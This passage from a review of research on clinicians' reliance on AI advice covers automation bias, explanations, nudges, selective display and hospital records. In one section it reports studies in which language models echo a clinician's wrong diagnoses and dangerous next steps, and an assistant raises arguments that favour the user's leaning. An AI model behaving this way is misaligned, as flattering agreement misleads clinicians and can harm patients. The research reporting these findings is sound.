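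The existing data might allow a rougher version of this check, which would use the same filters but predict one expert's unaided estimate from another expert's unaided estimate and the AI's estimate. No expert had seen the AI's estimate before making an unaided one, so any extra weight on the AI's estimate in the close cases would have to come from the images and the method.

Experts were also more confident when the AI's estimate was close to theirs, averaging 3.87 on a five-point scale, against 3.24 when it was far away. Rosbach's group interpret this as false reassurance. It could equally be that clearer images led to both higher confidence and closer agreement with the AI. Each expert had also rated their confidence in the first round, so the change between rounds would be more informative than the level in the second.

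### When patients' recoveries contradict the AI

Outside an experiment, a clinician can also discover a mistake by seeing what happens to the patients. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether physicians would use outcomes this way. They asked doctors to imagine treating an invented disease with a drug still in development. Each doctor saw 60 patients, one at a time. An AI had labelled half of them highly sensitive to the drug and half less sensitive. The doctor decided whether to give each patient the drug and then learned whether the patient recovered.

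The labels were unrelated to recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of patients in each group recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. At the end, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The researchers took the correct rating to be the difference between the two recovery rates, which was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

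| Experiment | AI label | Share of patients treated | Average rating | Correct rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First (105 physicians) | Highly sensitive | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| First (105 physicians) | Less sensitive | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Second (118 physicians) | Highly sensitive | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Second (118 physicians) | Less sensitive | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

In each experiment, the physicians mistakenly thought the drug worked better, by 18 to 20 points, for the patients the AI had labelled highly sensitive. In the second experiment, they also thought that a useless drug worked.

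Automation bias could explain the first error, since the physicians treated the labels as true. It does not explain the second very well, because physicians gave the useless drug a rating of 47 even for patients the AI said would respond poorly. Vinas and colleagues call this a causal illusion, in which people credit a remedy because they often use it and patients often recover. The ratings for "highly sensitive" patients were 69.5 and 67.6, both close to the 70% of treated patients who recovered in each experiment, so many physicians may have reported how often treated patients got better and ignored the untreated ones.

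Confirmation bias may have contributed through the physicians' choice of whom to treat. In the second experiment, the average physician withheld the drug from only six or seven of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and so had little chance to see that such patients recovered without it. But this does not explain their ratings for the other group, where they saw evidence against the drug on the screen and did not use it. The average physician left 19 patients in that group untreated, and about 13 of them would have recovered, the same proportion as among the 11 who got the drug.

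The researchers also consider a more charitable explanation, that physicians reasonably deferred to a classification they had no grounds to doubt. This is quite persuasive for the first experiment, in which a typical physician treated about 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other. With samples that small, even a perfect analysis could not have ruled out a 20-point difference in how well the two groups responded, so a physician who began by trusting the labels had no strong reason to stop.

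The same defence fails for the useless drug. Across both groups, a typical physician in the second experiment saw about 34 treated and 26 untreated patients, enough to rule out a benefit much above 25 points, but the average rating was 57.

So the results look like a general failure to learn from outcomes, in which the AI's labels determined which patients the physicians misjudged most. Little evidence suggests that the error was specific to AI. In earlier experiments by the same team, lay people made similar mistakes with a classification that was not described as AI-based. In the first experiment with physicians, neither their general attitudes towards AI nor their opinion of this system's reliability detectably affected whom they treated. The experiments did not include a group that saw the same labels from a human specialist, which would be a proper test.

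The conditions were also artificial. The physicians, recruited through an online survey platform, knew nothing about the patients except the label, and a real drug would have come with trial results. But feedback on a ward is usually slower and less complete. If physicians can't tell that a drug is useless from 60 immediate outcomes, ordinary experience seems unlikely to correct a mistake that AI advice supports.

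### When the AI has read the clinician's opinion first

The tumour-cell detector and the ear-infection model were not given the clinicians' answers, so when their output matched a clinician's answer, it was still based only on the case. But a doctor who consults a language model often types in a suspected diagnosis along with the symptoms, and the model's answer then depends partly on what the doctor already thinks.

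Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured how much a clinician's input changes AI recommendations. They gave 61 difficult published cases to eight language models. They ran some models at several settings for how long the model reasons before answering, for a total of 21 versions. Each version first worked from the case alone, then received the same case with a clinician's list of possible diagnoses and next steps, and an instruction to do its own analysis.

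The models named at least three of the clinician's diagnoses in 65.8% of runs without the clinician's list and 93.5% with it. For next steps, the share rose from 20.3% to 53.8%. The researchers also used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to rerun cases from the trial by Everett's group. In those runs, the share for diagnoses rose from 8.3% to 79.4%.

When the list came from an expert and contained the right diagnosis, all 21 model versions included that diagnosis more often, by 20.4 percentage points on average. Some of this gain was copying, since the answer was on the list. When the list came from an imaginary clinician who had missed the diagnosis, the models included it less often, by 5.4 points on average, and the drop was statistically significant in 14 of the 21 versions.

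The models varied widely around the average. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points after the misleading list, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro lost almost nothing. GPT-5 lost 10.4 points when it answered without extended reasoning and between 1.7 and 4.4 points at higher reasoning settings. All these models now have successors, which may be harder to mislead.

Models also repeated dangerous next steps from the misleading lists. Independent clinicians had graded the steps by the harm they could do. GPT-4o repeated 78% of those that could lead to death, and Gemini 3 Pro at its highest reasoning setting repeated 11%. A doctor who had suggested one of these steps would then see it again in what looked like an independent plan. One remedy is for doctors to tell the model when they are uncertain. When Lopez's group tried this on three models, it restored the accuracy lost to misleading lists and kept the benefit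 of good ones.

Agreement from a model that has read the doctor's opinion is therefore not independent evidence, and a doctor who treats it as such counts the same opinion twice. In the largest experiment on whether chatting with such a model strengthens people's existing beliefs, the chats weakened those beliefs instead, though the participants were lay people and the experiment included no medical cases.

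In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 participants ten decisions each from a set of 30, which included investing money, forecasting share prices and sharing a sum with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then made their decision after chatting with an ordinary AI assistant, chatting with one instructed to flatter them more, or not chatting at all. The ordinary assistant was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the participant's leaning than if it opposed it.

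Even so, among people who had leaned in opposite directions, those who chatted ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who did not. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% had expected the gap to widen. With the more flattering assistant, the gap narrowed less but did not detectably widen. This is probably because the chats contained useful information, including some counterarguments, and because people allowed for some flattery. Participants who used AI less often moved less from their initial leanings, perhaps because they were less used to allowing for flattery.

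Some participants in this experiment had no chat, which provides the comparison that the studies of clinicians lack. The result is a good reason not to assume that biased agreement entrenches mistakes, but it does not settle whether false confirmation does. The convergence is an average over everyone, including people whom the assistant talked out of a mistake. People who began with a wrong answer and heard only support for it could have become more stubborn without reversing the average. Participants also became more confident in their decisions after chatting, which would be harmful for those who were wrong. Doctors, who know more about their subject than these participants did about theirs, may be less open to counterarguments.

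Some proposals treat agreement between the clinician and the AI as a reason to stop checking. Kempt and Nagel suggest that an AI could provide the second opinion on a diagnosis, with another physician stepping in only if the AI's conclusion differs significantly from the first physician's. Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, in *AI and XAI Second Opinion*, object that this would not catch false confirmations. In the thesis, Rosenbacke argues instead that the need for a second human opinion should depend on the risk to the patient and the accuracy of the AI.

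In the melanoma data, Kempt and Nagel's rule would send another physician the 505 cases where the first physician and the AI disagreed, a third of the total. Concentrating on disagreements makes sense because 15% of the agreed diagnoses were wrong, compared with 34% of all the physicians' unaided diagnoses. But the rule would leave all 150 shared mistakes unreviewed. A hospital could find some of them by also sending a random sample of agreed cases, or all the high-risk ones, to another physician. It would need to send more if its AI receives the first physician's diagnosis before giving an opinion, because some disagreements that would have prompted a review would become agreements.

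## Do explanations, warnings or thresholds reduce the harm from wrong advice?

Some of these measures reduce the harm from wrong advice, but they often also reduce the benefit of right advice. A measure makes clinicians more discerning if it improves their decisions when the advice is wrong without worsening them when it is right, or improves them when it is right without worsening them when it is wrong.

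### Explanations

In theory, a clinician who can see why an AI system reached its answer will notice when the reason is bad. For this reason, the US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make their systems' logic open to review. Jabbour and colleagues tested the theory in a 2023 study in *JAMA* with 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 US states.

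Each clinician read vignettes about patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The first two vignettes came without AI advice, to measure unaided accuracy. The next six came with an AI model's ratings, and in three of these the researchers had deliberately biased the model. One biased model rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see an explanation with each rating and 231 to see the rating alone. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes the explanation as a heatmap of the parts of the chest X-ray that the model had used. For biased models, the heatmap highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

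| | Rating alone | Rating with heatmap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

Unaided accuracy was 73%, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. The biased model therefore lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and adding the heatmap reduced that loss by only 2.2 points, which could be due to chance. Most of the loss came from clinicians diagnosing diseases that patients did not have. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had designed the explanations to be obvious and expected clinicians to notice that something was wrong with the model.

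The explanations may have been harder to interpret than they seemed. A heatmap shows which part of an image a model used but not what it inferred from that part, so a doctor who sees a bright patch over the bones has to work out that the model is estimating the patient's age. Two-thirds of the participants did not know that AI could be biased against particular groups of patients. The heatmaps did no harm when the model was sound.

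In other imaging studies, adding explanations to AI advice produced small gains or none. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with AI and 88.5% with AI plus a heatmap. The 0.8-point gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis* reports that explanations raised dermatologists' balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on harmless lesions) by 2.8 points over AI without explanations.

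#### Explanations in words

Written explanations seem to be more persuasive than heatmaps, at least for lay people. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is a preprint of a study that *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. The researchers asked 623 people without medical training to tell melanomas from harmless moles, and randomly assigned them to one of four displays. Each person judged 12 photographs with and without an AI prediction, which was right for ten and wrong for two. The table shows by how many percentage points the advice raised or lowered their accuracy.

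| Shown with the prediction | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Text from a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The text made both the benefit and the harm about 1.5 times as large as with the prediction alone. One would expect this if the text made people defer more without helping them judge the advice. Participants found the text more convincing than other explanations even when dermatologists had rated it as poor.

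Overall, though, the people who read the text improved most, by 7.7 points compared with 4.8 with the prediction alone, because the AI was right five times out of six. On these figures, the text would be the better choice unless the AI was wrong in more than about four cases out of ten. The people it misled would still be worse off, and in melanoma screening one missed cancer may matter more than several unnecessary referrals.

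Xu's group also tested 153 primary care physicians on a harder task, naming a skin disease from a photograph. Without AI advice, they named the right disease first only 11.5% of the time. The advice raised this by 25.8 percentage points when they saw only the prediction and by 17.7 when they also saw the text. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, writes that clinicians did best with the prediction alone, but Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that the difference was not significant.

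Wrong advice hardly changed the physicians' accuracy with any of the four displays, and Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians resist it. That conclusion seems too generous, because the physicians were wrong nine times in ten and had few right answers to lose. A physician who replaced a wrong answer with the AI's wrong answer would have followed bad advice without becoming less accurate. The comparison with 320 medical students, who did the same task and relied on the AI more, is better evidence that expertise helps.

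The text did give physicians one benefit, a better idea of when they might be wrong. Their confidence correlated more strongly with their accuracy when they had the text (0.49) than when they had no AI (0.08).

#### The format matters

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, with scans, and randomly assigned them to work alone or with one of three kinds of written advice from GPT-4. The advice was a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with reasons, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

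Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without advice and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the bare diagnosis (95% interval 0.3 to 14.2). The ranked list did little good. When GPT-4's first choice was wrong, radiologists who saw the list gave the same answer in 63% to 80% of cases, compared with 25% to 31% for the bare diagnosis and 30% for step-by-step reasoning. This conflicts with the advice of medical teachers, who recommend listing alternatives to guard against settling on one diagnosis too early. Spitzer's group suggest that a list of five looks complete, so readers stop thinking about what is missing.

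They also conclude that reasoning helps radiologists catch the model's errors. That may be true compared with the list, but radiologists who saw the reasoning repeated wrong answers about as often as those who saw only the diagnosis. They agreed with right answers somewhat more often, in 91% to 94% of cases against 81% to 90%. So the reasoning still seems to have improved discernment, by making good advice easier to accept without making bad advice more persuasive.

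The prompts also produced advice of different quality. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step, 15 when it gave a bare diagnosis and 13 when it gave a list and the first item was counted as its answer. The one extra right answer from step-by-step reasoning, compared with a bare diagnosis, could account for up to 5 of the 7.2 points. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning remained after a statistical adjustment for whether the advice was right, but was no longer significant when the researchers kept only cases in which all three versions were right or all three were wrong.

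Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* reports results that seem closer to the lay results. Physicians saw either local explanations, which point to features of the particular image, or global ones, which describe how the system reaches its decisions. When the advice was right, physicians were correct 92.8% of the time with local explanations and 85.3% with global ones. When it was wrong, they were correct 23.6% of the time with local explanations and 26.1% with global ones. Local explanations also made them trust the AI faster, whether or not it was right.

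### Accuracy cues

A warning can cover how reliable a system is in general or how reliable a particular answer is. Qazi and colleagues' 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested both kinds together. In the trial, 72 physicians with training in AI worked through six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the vignettes.

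Physicians in the treatment group first saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, and then saw a numerical accuracy rating and a traffic light, such as red for low confidence, beside each recommendation. The rating was an average across three language models from different families. The control group saw only the recommendations. Reviewers who did not know which group each physician was in scored the treatment group 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

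The nudge's 7.6-point gain is useful if it holds up. Planted errors lowered scores by 14 points in the group's first trial, so a nudge of this size might offset about half of that loss, although the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT. But the 7.6 points are an average over all six cases. If the whole gain came from the three cases with errors, scores on those cases rose by about 15 points. If physicians also scored lower on the other three because an amber light led them to reject good advice, the average combines an even larger gain on the cases with errors and a loss on the others.

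The trial also can't show which part of the nudge worked, because everyone in the treatment group got both parts. The general accuracy figure could have helped by reminding physicians that ChatGPT makes mistakes. It could equally have hurt, because a high score on medical tests is a reason to trust the next answer, and the traffic light might have had to offset that effect. To separate the effects, researchers would need four groups: neither part, the accuracy figure alone, the traffic light alone, and both. Unless the effect of one part depended on the other, this needn't take many more physicians, because half of all participants would see each part.

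The traffic light is also more than a nudge, because a red light reflects what is in effect a review of the answer by three other models. Physicians could therefore improve simply by obeying it. That may be a good way to protect patients, but they would then be relying on several models instead of one.

Planted errors probably make this method look more effective than it is. ChatGPT did not make these mistakes itself, so there is no particular reason to expect similar models to share them. When a language model gets a hard case wrong on its own, the others may well make the same mistake and give the answer a green light. The physician would then see four systems agree on a wrong answer. A trial using ChatGPT's own errors would show how often this happens.

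### Hiding the advice most likely to mislead

A system could withhold doubtful advice instead of labelling it. One rule for doing so comes from an experiment on torn knee ligaments. Forty clinicians, from sports-medicine specialists to general orthopaedic surgeons, each diagnosed 200 knee scans with and without AI advice, two weeks apart and in random order.

In 8,000 aided readings, the AI's advice corrected clinicians' errors 833 times and misled them 132 times. Clinicians were right 87.2% of the time alone and 96.4% with the AI. They also did better with the AI than the AI did alone (about 91%), unlike in most other experiments. They adopted right advice in 97% of the cases they had otherwise got wrong, and resisted wrong advice in 76% of the cases they had otherwise got right.

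Still, those 132 readings made up almost half of the 290 mistakes that remained. Clinicians saw the AI's confidence in each answer, with a matching colour, and had been told beforehand that low-confidence answers were unreliable. The AI misled them most often on those answers. All 20 clinicians who were interviewed denied that it had misled them. Every clinician in the experiment had received the warning, so the results can't show how much it helped.

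To find out when advice does more harm than good, the researchers sorted each reading into one of three outcomes: misled, no effect, or corrected. They then fitted an ordinal logistic regression, a model for outcomes that run from worse to better. In simplified form:

Log-odds of a better outcome = f(AI output) + clinician group + difficulty of the scan

Here the AI output is the estimated probability of a torn ligament, f is a flexible curve, and difficulty is the share of clinicians who misread the scan without AI. The fitted chances that the AI would correct a clinician and that it would mislead one were equal at outputs of 0.10 and 0.88. Between those values, where the AI's output was least certain, it was more likely to mislead than to correct. The proposed rule hides the AI's answer in that range and shows it otherwise.

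Only 16 of the 200 scans fell in the range. Hiding the advice on them would have cut misleading events from 132 to 77 (42%) and corrections from 833 to 806. Total mistakes would have fallen less sharply, from 290 to 265, raising accuracy from 96.4% to 96.7%. Most of the remaining harm came from wrong answers that the AI gave with confidence, which no rule based on confidence will catch.

These are estimates from a simulation, because no clinician used the rule. The researchers took each clinician's unaided diagnosis for the 16 scans and their aided diagnosis for the rest. They also used the same readings to choose the range and to measure its benefit, which tends to exaggerate the benefit. The regression may also have the wrong form, because a standard ordinal model assumes that whatever makes clinicians more likely to be corrected makes them less likely to be misled. Clinicians without sports-medicine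 training were corrected more often than the specialists (36 times each against four) but also misled more often (4.5 times against 1.6). A model with a separate equation for each outcome could represent this.

The simulation's boldest assumption is that clinicians who see no advice behave as if there were no AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) gives a reason to doubt this. In this experiment on treating acute respiratory failure, 125 clinicians saw inaccurate AI predictions and another 134 had them withheld. Treatment decisions were right 55% of the time with the inaccurate predictions and 62% without them, a difference that was not significant. But withholding predictions increased false negatives, or failures to treat patients who needed treatment. This increase appeared only among clinicians who had not used AI in practice before.

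Clinicians may have taken the absence of a prediction to mean that the AI had found nothing, much as the breast-screening readers missed cancers that their AI had not marked. A message such as "the system cannot assess this patient" might prevent that. The test of selective display was also easier than real use, because the researchers withheld predictions they knew to be wrong. A real system can only estimate which predictions are wrong, so it will also withhold some correct ones.

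### Making people think first

Doctors have long used checklists and diagnostic time-outs to interrupt hasty judgements. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, adapted these techniques, known as cognitive forcing, to AI advice. They showed pictures of meals to 199 lay people recruited online and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI named the right ingredient three times out of four.

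The experiment tested three forms of forcing. Some participants had to answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some saw it only if they clicked a button. The other participants either saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately or had no AI. The results below are the share of participants who picked the right ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | AI shown at once | AI with forcing |
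| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing more than tripled accuracy where the AI was wrong, though people would still have done much better on those meals without AI. The three forms of forcing did not differ significantly. Overall accuracy barely changed, so forcing must have lowered accuracy where the AI was right. If the AI was wrong on a quarter of all meals, a gain of 19 points on those meals and 1 point overall implies a loss of about 5 points on the rest. On those numbers, forcing improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about one time in five. Participants also disliked the interfaces that best protected them from wrong advice.

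Later tests are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people on the risk of violence in psychiatric patients. Three forcing methods failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues had similarly found that people who enjoy such thinking gained more.

In Xu's skin-disease experiment, some physicians gave a diagnosis before seeing the AI's prediction, while others saw the prediction from the start and then reconsidered with it hidden. The two groups' final accuracy differed by 2 points, well within what chance could produce (95% interval −9 to 5). This agrees with Everett's trial, in which average scores hardly depended on whether the physician or the AI went first.

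Xu and colleagues nevertheless call their results "clear evidence" for having the clinician answer first. They base this on the share of "deferential" participants, those who were right only on cases where the AI was also right. Among physicians who read a language model's explanation, this share was 19 percentage points higher when the AI went first. But at the average unaided accuracy of 11.5%, a physician who ignored the AI completely would have about a three in four chance of getting all two or three wrong-advice cases wrong, and so of being counted as deferential. The difference may reflect some real anchoring, but it is weak support for redesigning a clinic's workflow.

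### More discerning, or only less trusting?

Step-by-step reasoning is the explanation most likely to have made clinicians more discerning, because radiologists who saw it accepted more of the right advice and no more of the wrong. However, this evidence comes from 20 cases, and the quality of the advice differed between groups. The traffic light may have had the same effect, but we can't tell from Qazi's average. Heatmaps had little effect. Text for lay people and local explanations for physicians mostly made users follow advice more. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) similarly argues that, in the wider literature, nearly every kind of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give to advice but doesn't necessarily help them tell right advice from wrong.

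Cognitive forcing mainly made lay people follow the AI's advice less. The effect was somewhat selective, since they gained far more when the AI was wrong than they lost when it was right, but no test has shown the same in clinicians. Hiding doubtful answers spares clinicians from having to judge them, but doesn't make clinicians better at judging the answers they still see.

A waiting screen gives a doctor more time but no new evidence about whether the answer is right. A rating of the individual answer provides such evidence, and so may a chain of reasoning that the doctor can check against the scan. Physicians in the CORA experiment seemed to treat citations as evidence too, since they resisted wrong advice far more often when no cited passage seemed to support it than when one did. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when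 checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem from scratch.

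## What do records from routine care show?

Hospital records cover far more decisions than experiments do, and the clinicians in them are treating real patients. A typical radiology log contains the AI advice, the final report, and the times at which the radiologist opened the scan and signed the report. Some logs also contain a later outcome, such as a repeat scan or a cancer diagnosis. Logs usually lack the radiologist's initial judgement, because hospitals don't ask radiologists to record an answer before seeing the AI's.

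If a record doesn't include the clinician's initial judgement, different events can look the same. Suppose the AI finds no clot in a patient's lungs, the radiologist reports no clot, and the patient turns out to have one. The radiologist may have suspected a clot but dropped the idea after seeing the AI's result, which is a negative consultation. They may have missed the clot and stopped looking because the AI agreed, which is false confirmation. They may also have missed it for reasons unrelated to the AI.

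### Agreement with a clot detector

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) analyses 117,063 scans for suspected pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. The scans come from eight sites of a large American health system between 2012 and 2024, and 389 radiologists signed the reports. The sites introduced an AI detector between August 2019 and July 2022, and 187 of the radiologists read scans after that. When the detector finds a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the queue and shows an orange alert with a heatmap. Otherwise it shows a grey indicator.

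The average radiologist agreed with 84.1% of the AI's positive results and 97.2% of its negative ones. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues conclude that radiologists accept negative results more readily. But radiologists reported a clot in only about 10% of scans, so two competent readers would agree on most negatives even if neither influenced the other. The table compares the 53,880 scans that have an AI result with what two hypothetical readers would report if they never learned each other's answers. It assumes that 10% of patients have a clot, that each reader catches 90% of clots and wrongly reports one in 1% of clot-free scans, and that the readers' errors are unrelated.

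| | Recorded | Two readers who never confer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both found a clot | 8.9% | 8.1% |
| Only the AI found a clot | 1.7% | 1.8% |
| Only the radiologist found a clot | 1.6% | 1.8% |
| Neither found a clot | 87.8% | 88.3% |

The invented readers agree on 82% of the AI's positive results and 98% of its negative ones. Counted scan by scan, the real figures are 84% and 98%. So the gap between the two rates needs no bias to explain it. (This doesn't prove that the AI had no influence, because other assumptions about accuracy would leave room for some.)

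Changes over time are more informative. Radiologists rejected about 30% of the AI's positive results in the first year and 12% to 13% by the second, and the rate then roughly levelled off. Goldsmith-Pinkham's group can't tell whether the drop reflects automation bias or trust in a system that had proved reliable. The yearly rates also weight all sites equally, so a few small sites may account for part of the drop.

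The AI flags 10.7% of scans, and the share of those flags that radiologists rejected fell by 18 percentage points. If they had simply given in to flags they would once have rejected, they should have reported clots in nearly two more scans per hundred. But the share of scans with a reported clot hardly changed, from 10.11% before the AI to 10.25% with it. This is some, but not strong, evidence against widespread deference, because the share of scans from emergency departments rose from 56% to 75% over the same period, which may have changed how many patients really had clots.

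The group plans two further comparisons to separate the AI's influence from independent agreement. The sites adopted the AI at different times, so the researchers can compare changes at a site that has just adopted it with changes at sites that have not yet done so. They also hope to compare radiologists, since patients reach one or another more or less by chance. The first comparison may be weak because the three largest sites, with 75% of the scans, all started within two weeks of each other, a few months before the pandemic.

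For the typical radiologist, 99.7% of alerts arrived after they had opened the scan. Many radiologists may therefore have already formed an opinion by then. Hospitals could also record these initial judgements by keeping any drafts that radiologists wrote before the alert.

#### How much did radiologists differ?

In the first year, the 5% of radiologists who disagreed most with the AI rejected about 65% or more of its positive results. That threshold fell to 30% by the second year, then rose to about 50% by the fifth. The median radiologist's rejection rate fell from about 20% to zero.

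Some of this spread must be luck. A radiologist with the median workload reads about five such scans a month and so sees about seven flagged scans a year. If every such radiologist had the same 16% chance of rejecting each flag, nearly a third would reject none in a year, and about one in eleven would reject three or more.

Women agreed with 88.4% of positive results and men with 82.0%, a barely statistically significant difference. Agreement was highest, at 91%, among radiologists who hovered the mouse over about a quarter of the alerts. It was 81% among both those who rarely hovered and those who hovered most. Goldsmith-Pinkham's group suggest that radiologists who rarely hover ignore the alerts, while those who hover most examine them critically. That distinction would matter for a simulation because the two groups have the same agreement rate, but the logs record only mouse position and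 can't confirm the explanation.

### Who was right when they disagreed?

The study did not independently check whether each patient had a clot, so it can't show whether accuracy changed. Its abstract reports no change in patient mortality, but the share of patients who died within 30 days rose from 4.34% to 5.13%, well beyond what chance would produce. The share who died within a year hardly changed (11.71% to 11.84%). The early rise is not evidence that the AI did harm, because the pandemic and the shift towards emergency patients could easily explain it, but it does make the mortality figures poor evidence that the AI was safe.

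Repeat scans do little to show whether the radiologist or the AI was right, partly because only 3.8% of patients had another scan within 30 days. Judging from the published percentages, about 26 of those patients had a positive AI result that the radiologist had rejected. In eight of the 26, the radiologist and the AI both found a clot on the second scan, but these may have been missed clots or new ones. In about 48 patients, only the radiologist had found a clot on the first scan. The radiologist and the AI both read the second scan as clear in 26 of these patients, but treatment may have dissolved the clot in the meantime.

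Iversen (2026), in *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists*, describes a study by researchers at Northwell Health, another American health system. The AI and the radiologists agreed on 97.8% of 32,501 scans, and the researchers had specialists review the disagreements. The counts below are estimates from the published percentages.

| Disagreement | Scans | Specialists sided with the radiologist |
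| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the AI found a clot | About 175 | 85.6% |
| Only the radiologist found a clot | About 540 | 89.8% |

Radiologists dismissed about 25 real clots that the AI had flagged, and they found about 485 that it had missed. They rejected 6% of the AI's positive results, usually correctly, compared with 16% in the larger study.

The Northwell researchers put the sensitivity of radiologists with AI at 99.2%. The specialists reviewed only the cases where the radiologist and the AI disagreed, so the review can't detect omission errors, and the figure leaves out every clot that both missed. If there were a hundred such clots, sensitivity would be about 96%.

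An earlier before-and-after study did measure accuracy on all scans. According to AuntMinnie's *How effective is AI for detecting PE on CTPA studies?*, 42 radiologists read 503 scans without AI and 1,023 with it. Diagnostic Imaging reports that they missed 12.3% of clots without AI and 6.1% with it. The difference was not statistically significant, as the rates correspond to only about nine missed clots without AI and ten with it. Still, there was no sign that radiologists missed a larger share of clots once they had the AI.

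### Cancers that the AI did not mark

*Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* examines 18 breast cancers that were missed at screening and found before the next round, in women with earlier breast surgery or biopsy clips. The AI had given eight of the mammograms a low risk score, marked the wrong part of the breast in seven, and marked the cancer in three. Any of the first 15 misses could be an omission error, but nine of the 18 cancers were found only on MRI, so they may have been invisible on the mammogram. In the last three cases, the radiologists rejected good advice if they had the AI's marks on screen.

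Cancers that AI does not mark are rare in ordinary screening. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* reports the scores an AI gave to past examinations from ten Norwegian centres. Only 1.8% of the cancers that radiologists had found were among the 70% of examinations with the lowest scores. If screening finds six cancers per thousand women, that is one cancer in about 6,500 of the low-scoring examinations. The AI did much worse on cancers that surfaced between screening rounds, with only 38% of them among the 10% of examinations with the highest scores.

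*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports the PRAIM study, in which 119 radiologists at 12 sites in Germany's screening programme used an AI that labelled examinations as normal or suspicious when it was confident and otherwise gave no prediction. According to a review, *Application of ultrasound in combination with other methods in gynecological disease*, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per thousand among 260,739 women screened with AI, 17.6% more than among the women screened without it. The study was observational, so the two groups of women may have differed, but the randomised Swedish trial also found a higher detection rate with AI.

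If radiologists follow an AI's false alarms, they should call more women back for tests. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* combines six studies of recall rates and finds no consistent effect. Recalls fell by about 20% in a Danish programme and an American practice, rose by 13% in a Spanish programme, and hardly changed in Germany. The review attributes the differences to where each programme set its threshold and how it settled disagreements. A hospital whose AI raises few alarms can therefore have few unnecessary recalls even if its radiologists trust the AI too readily.

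### Colonoscopy on days without AI

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on doctors who worked with AI on some days and without it on others. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced a program that marks polyps during colonoscopy. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the program was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

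Before AI was introduced, the clinicians found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795). Afterwards, on days without AI, they found at least one in 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

This could be a loss of skill, or a habit of searching less carefully that the endoscopists formed on days with AI and carried over to days without it. Budzyń's group favour an explanation of the second kind, in which doctors who rely on the AI become less motivated and less focused without it. Neither would be automation bias, because there was no advice on the screen to follow or rely on.

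The AI may not have been the cause. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, says this extra workload is a possible cause (quoted in Science Media Centre España, 2025). Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the researchers had no data on how long endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find.

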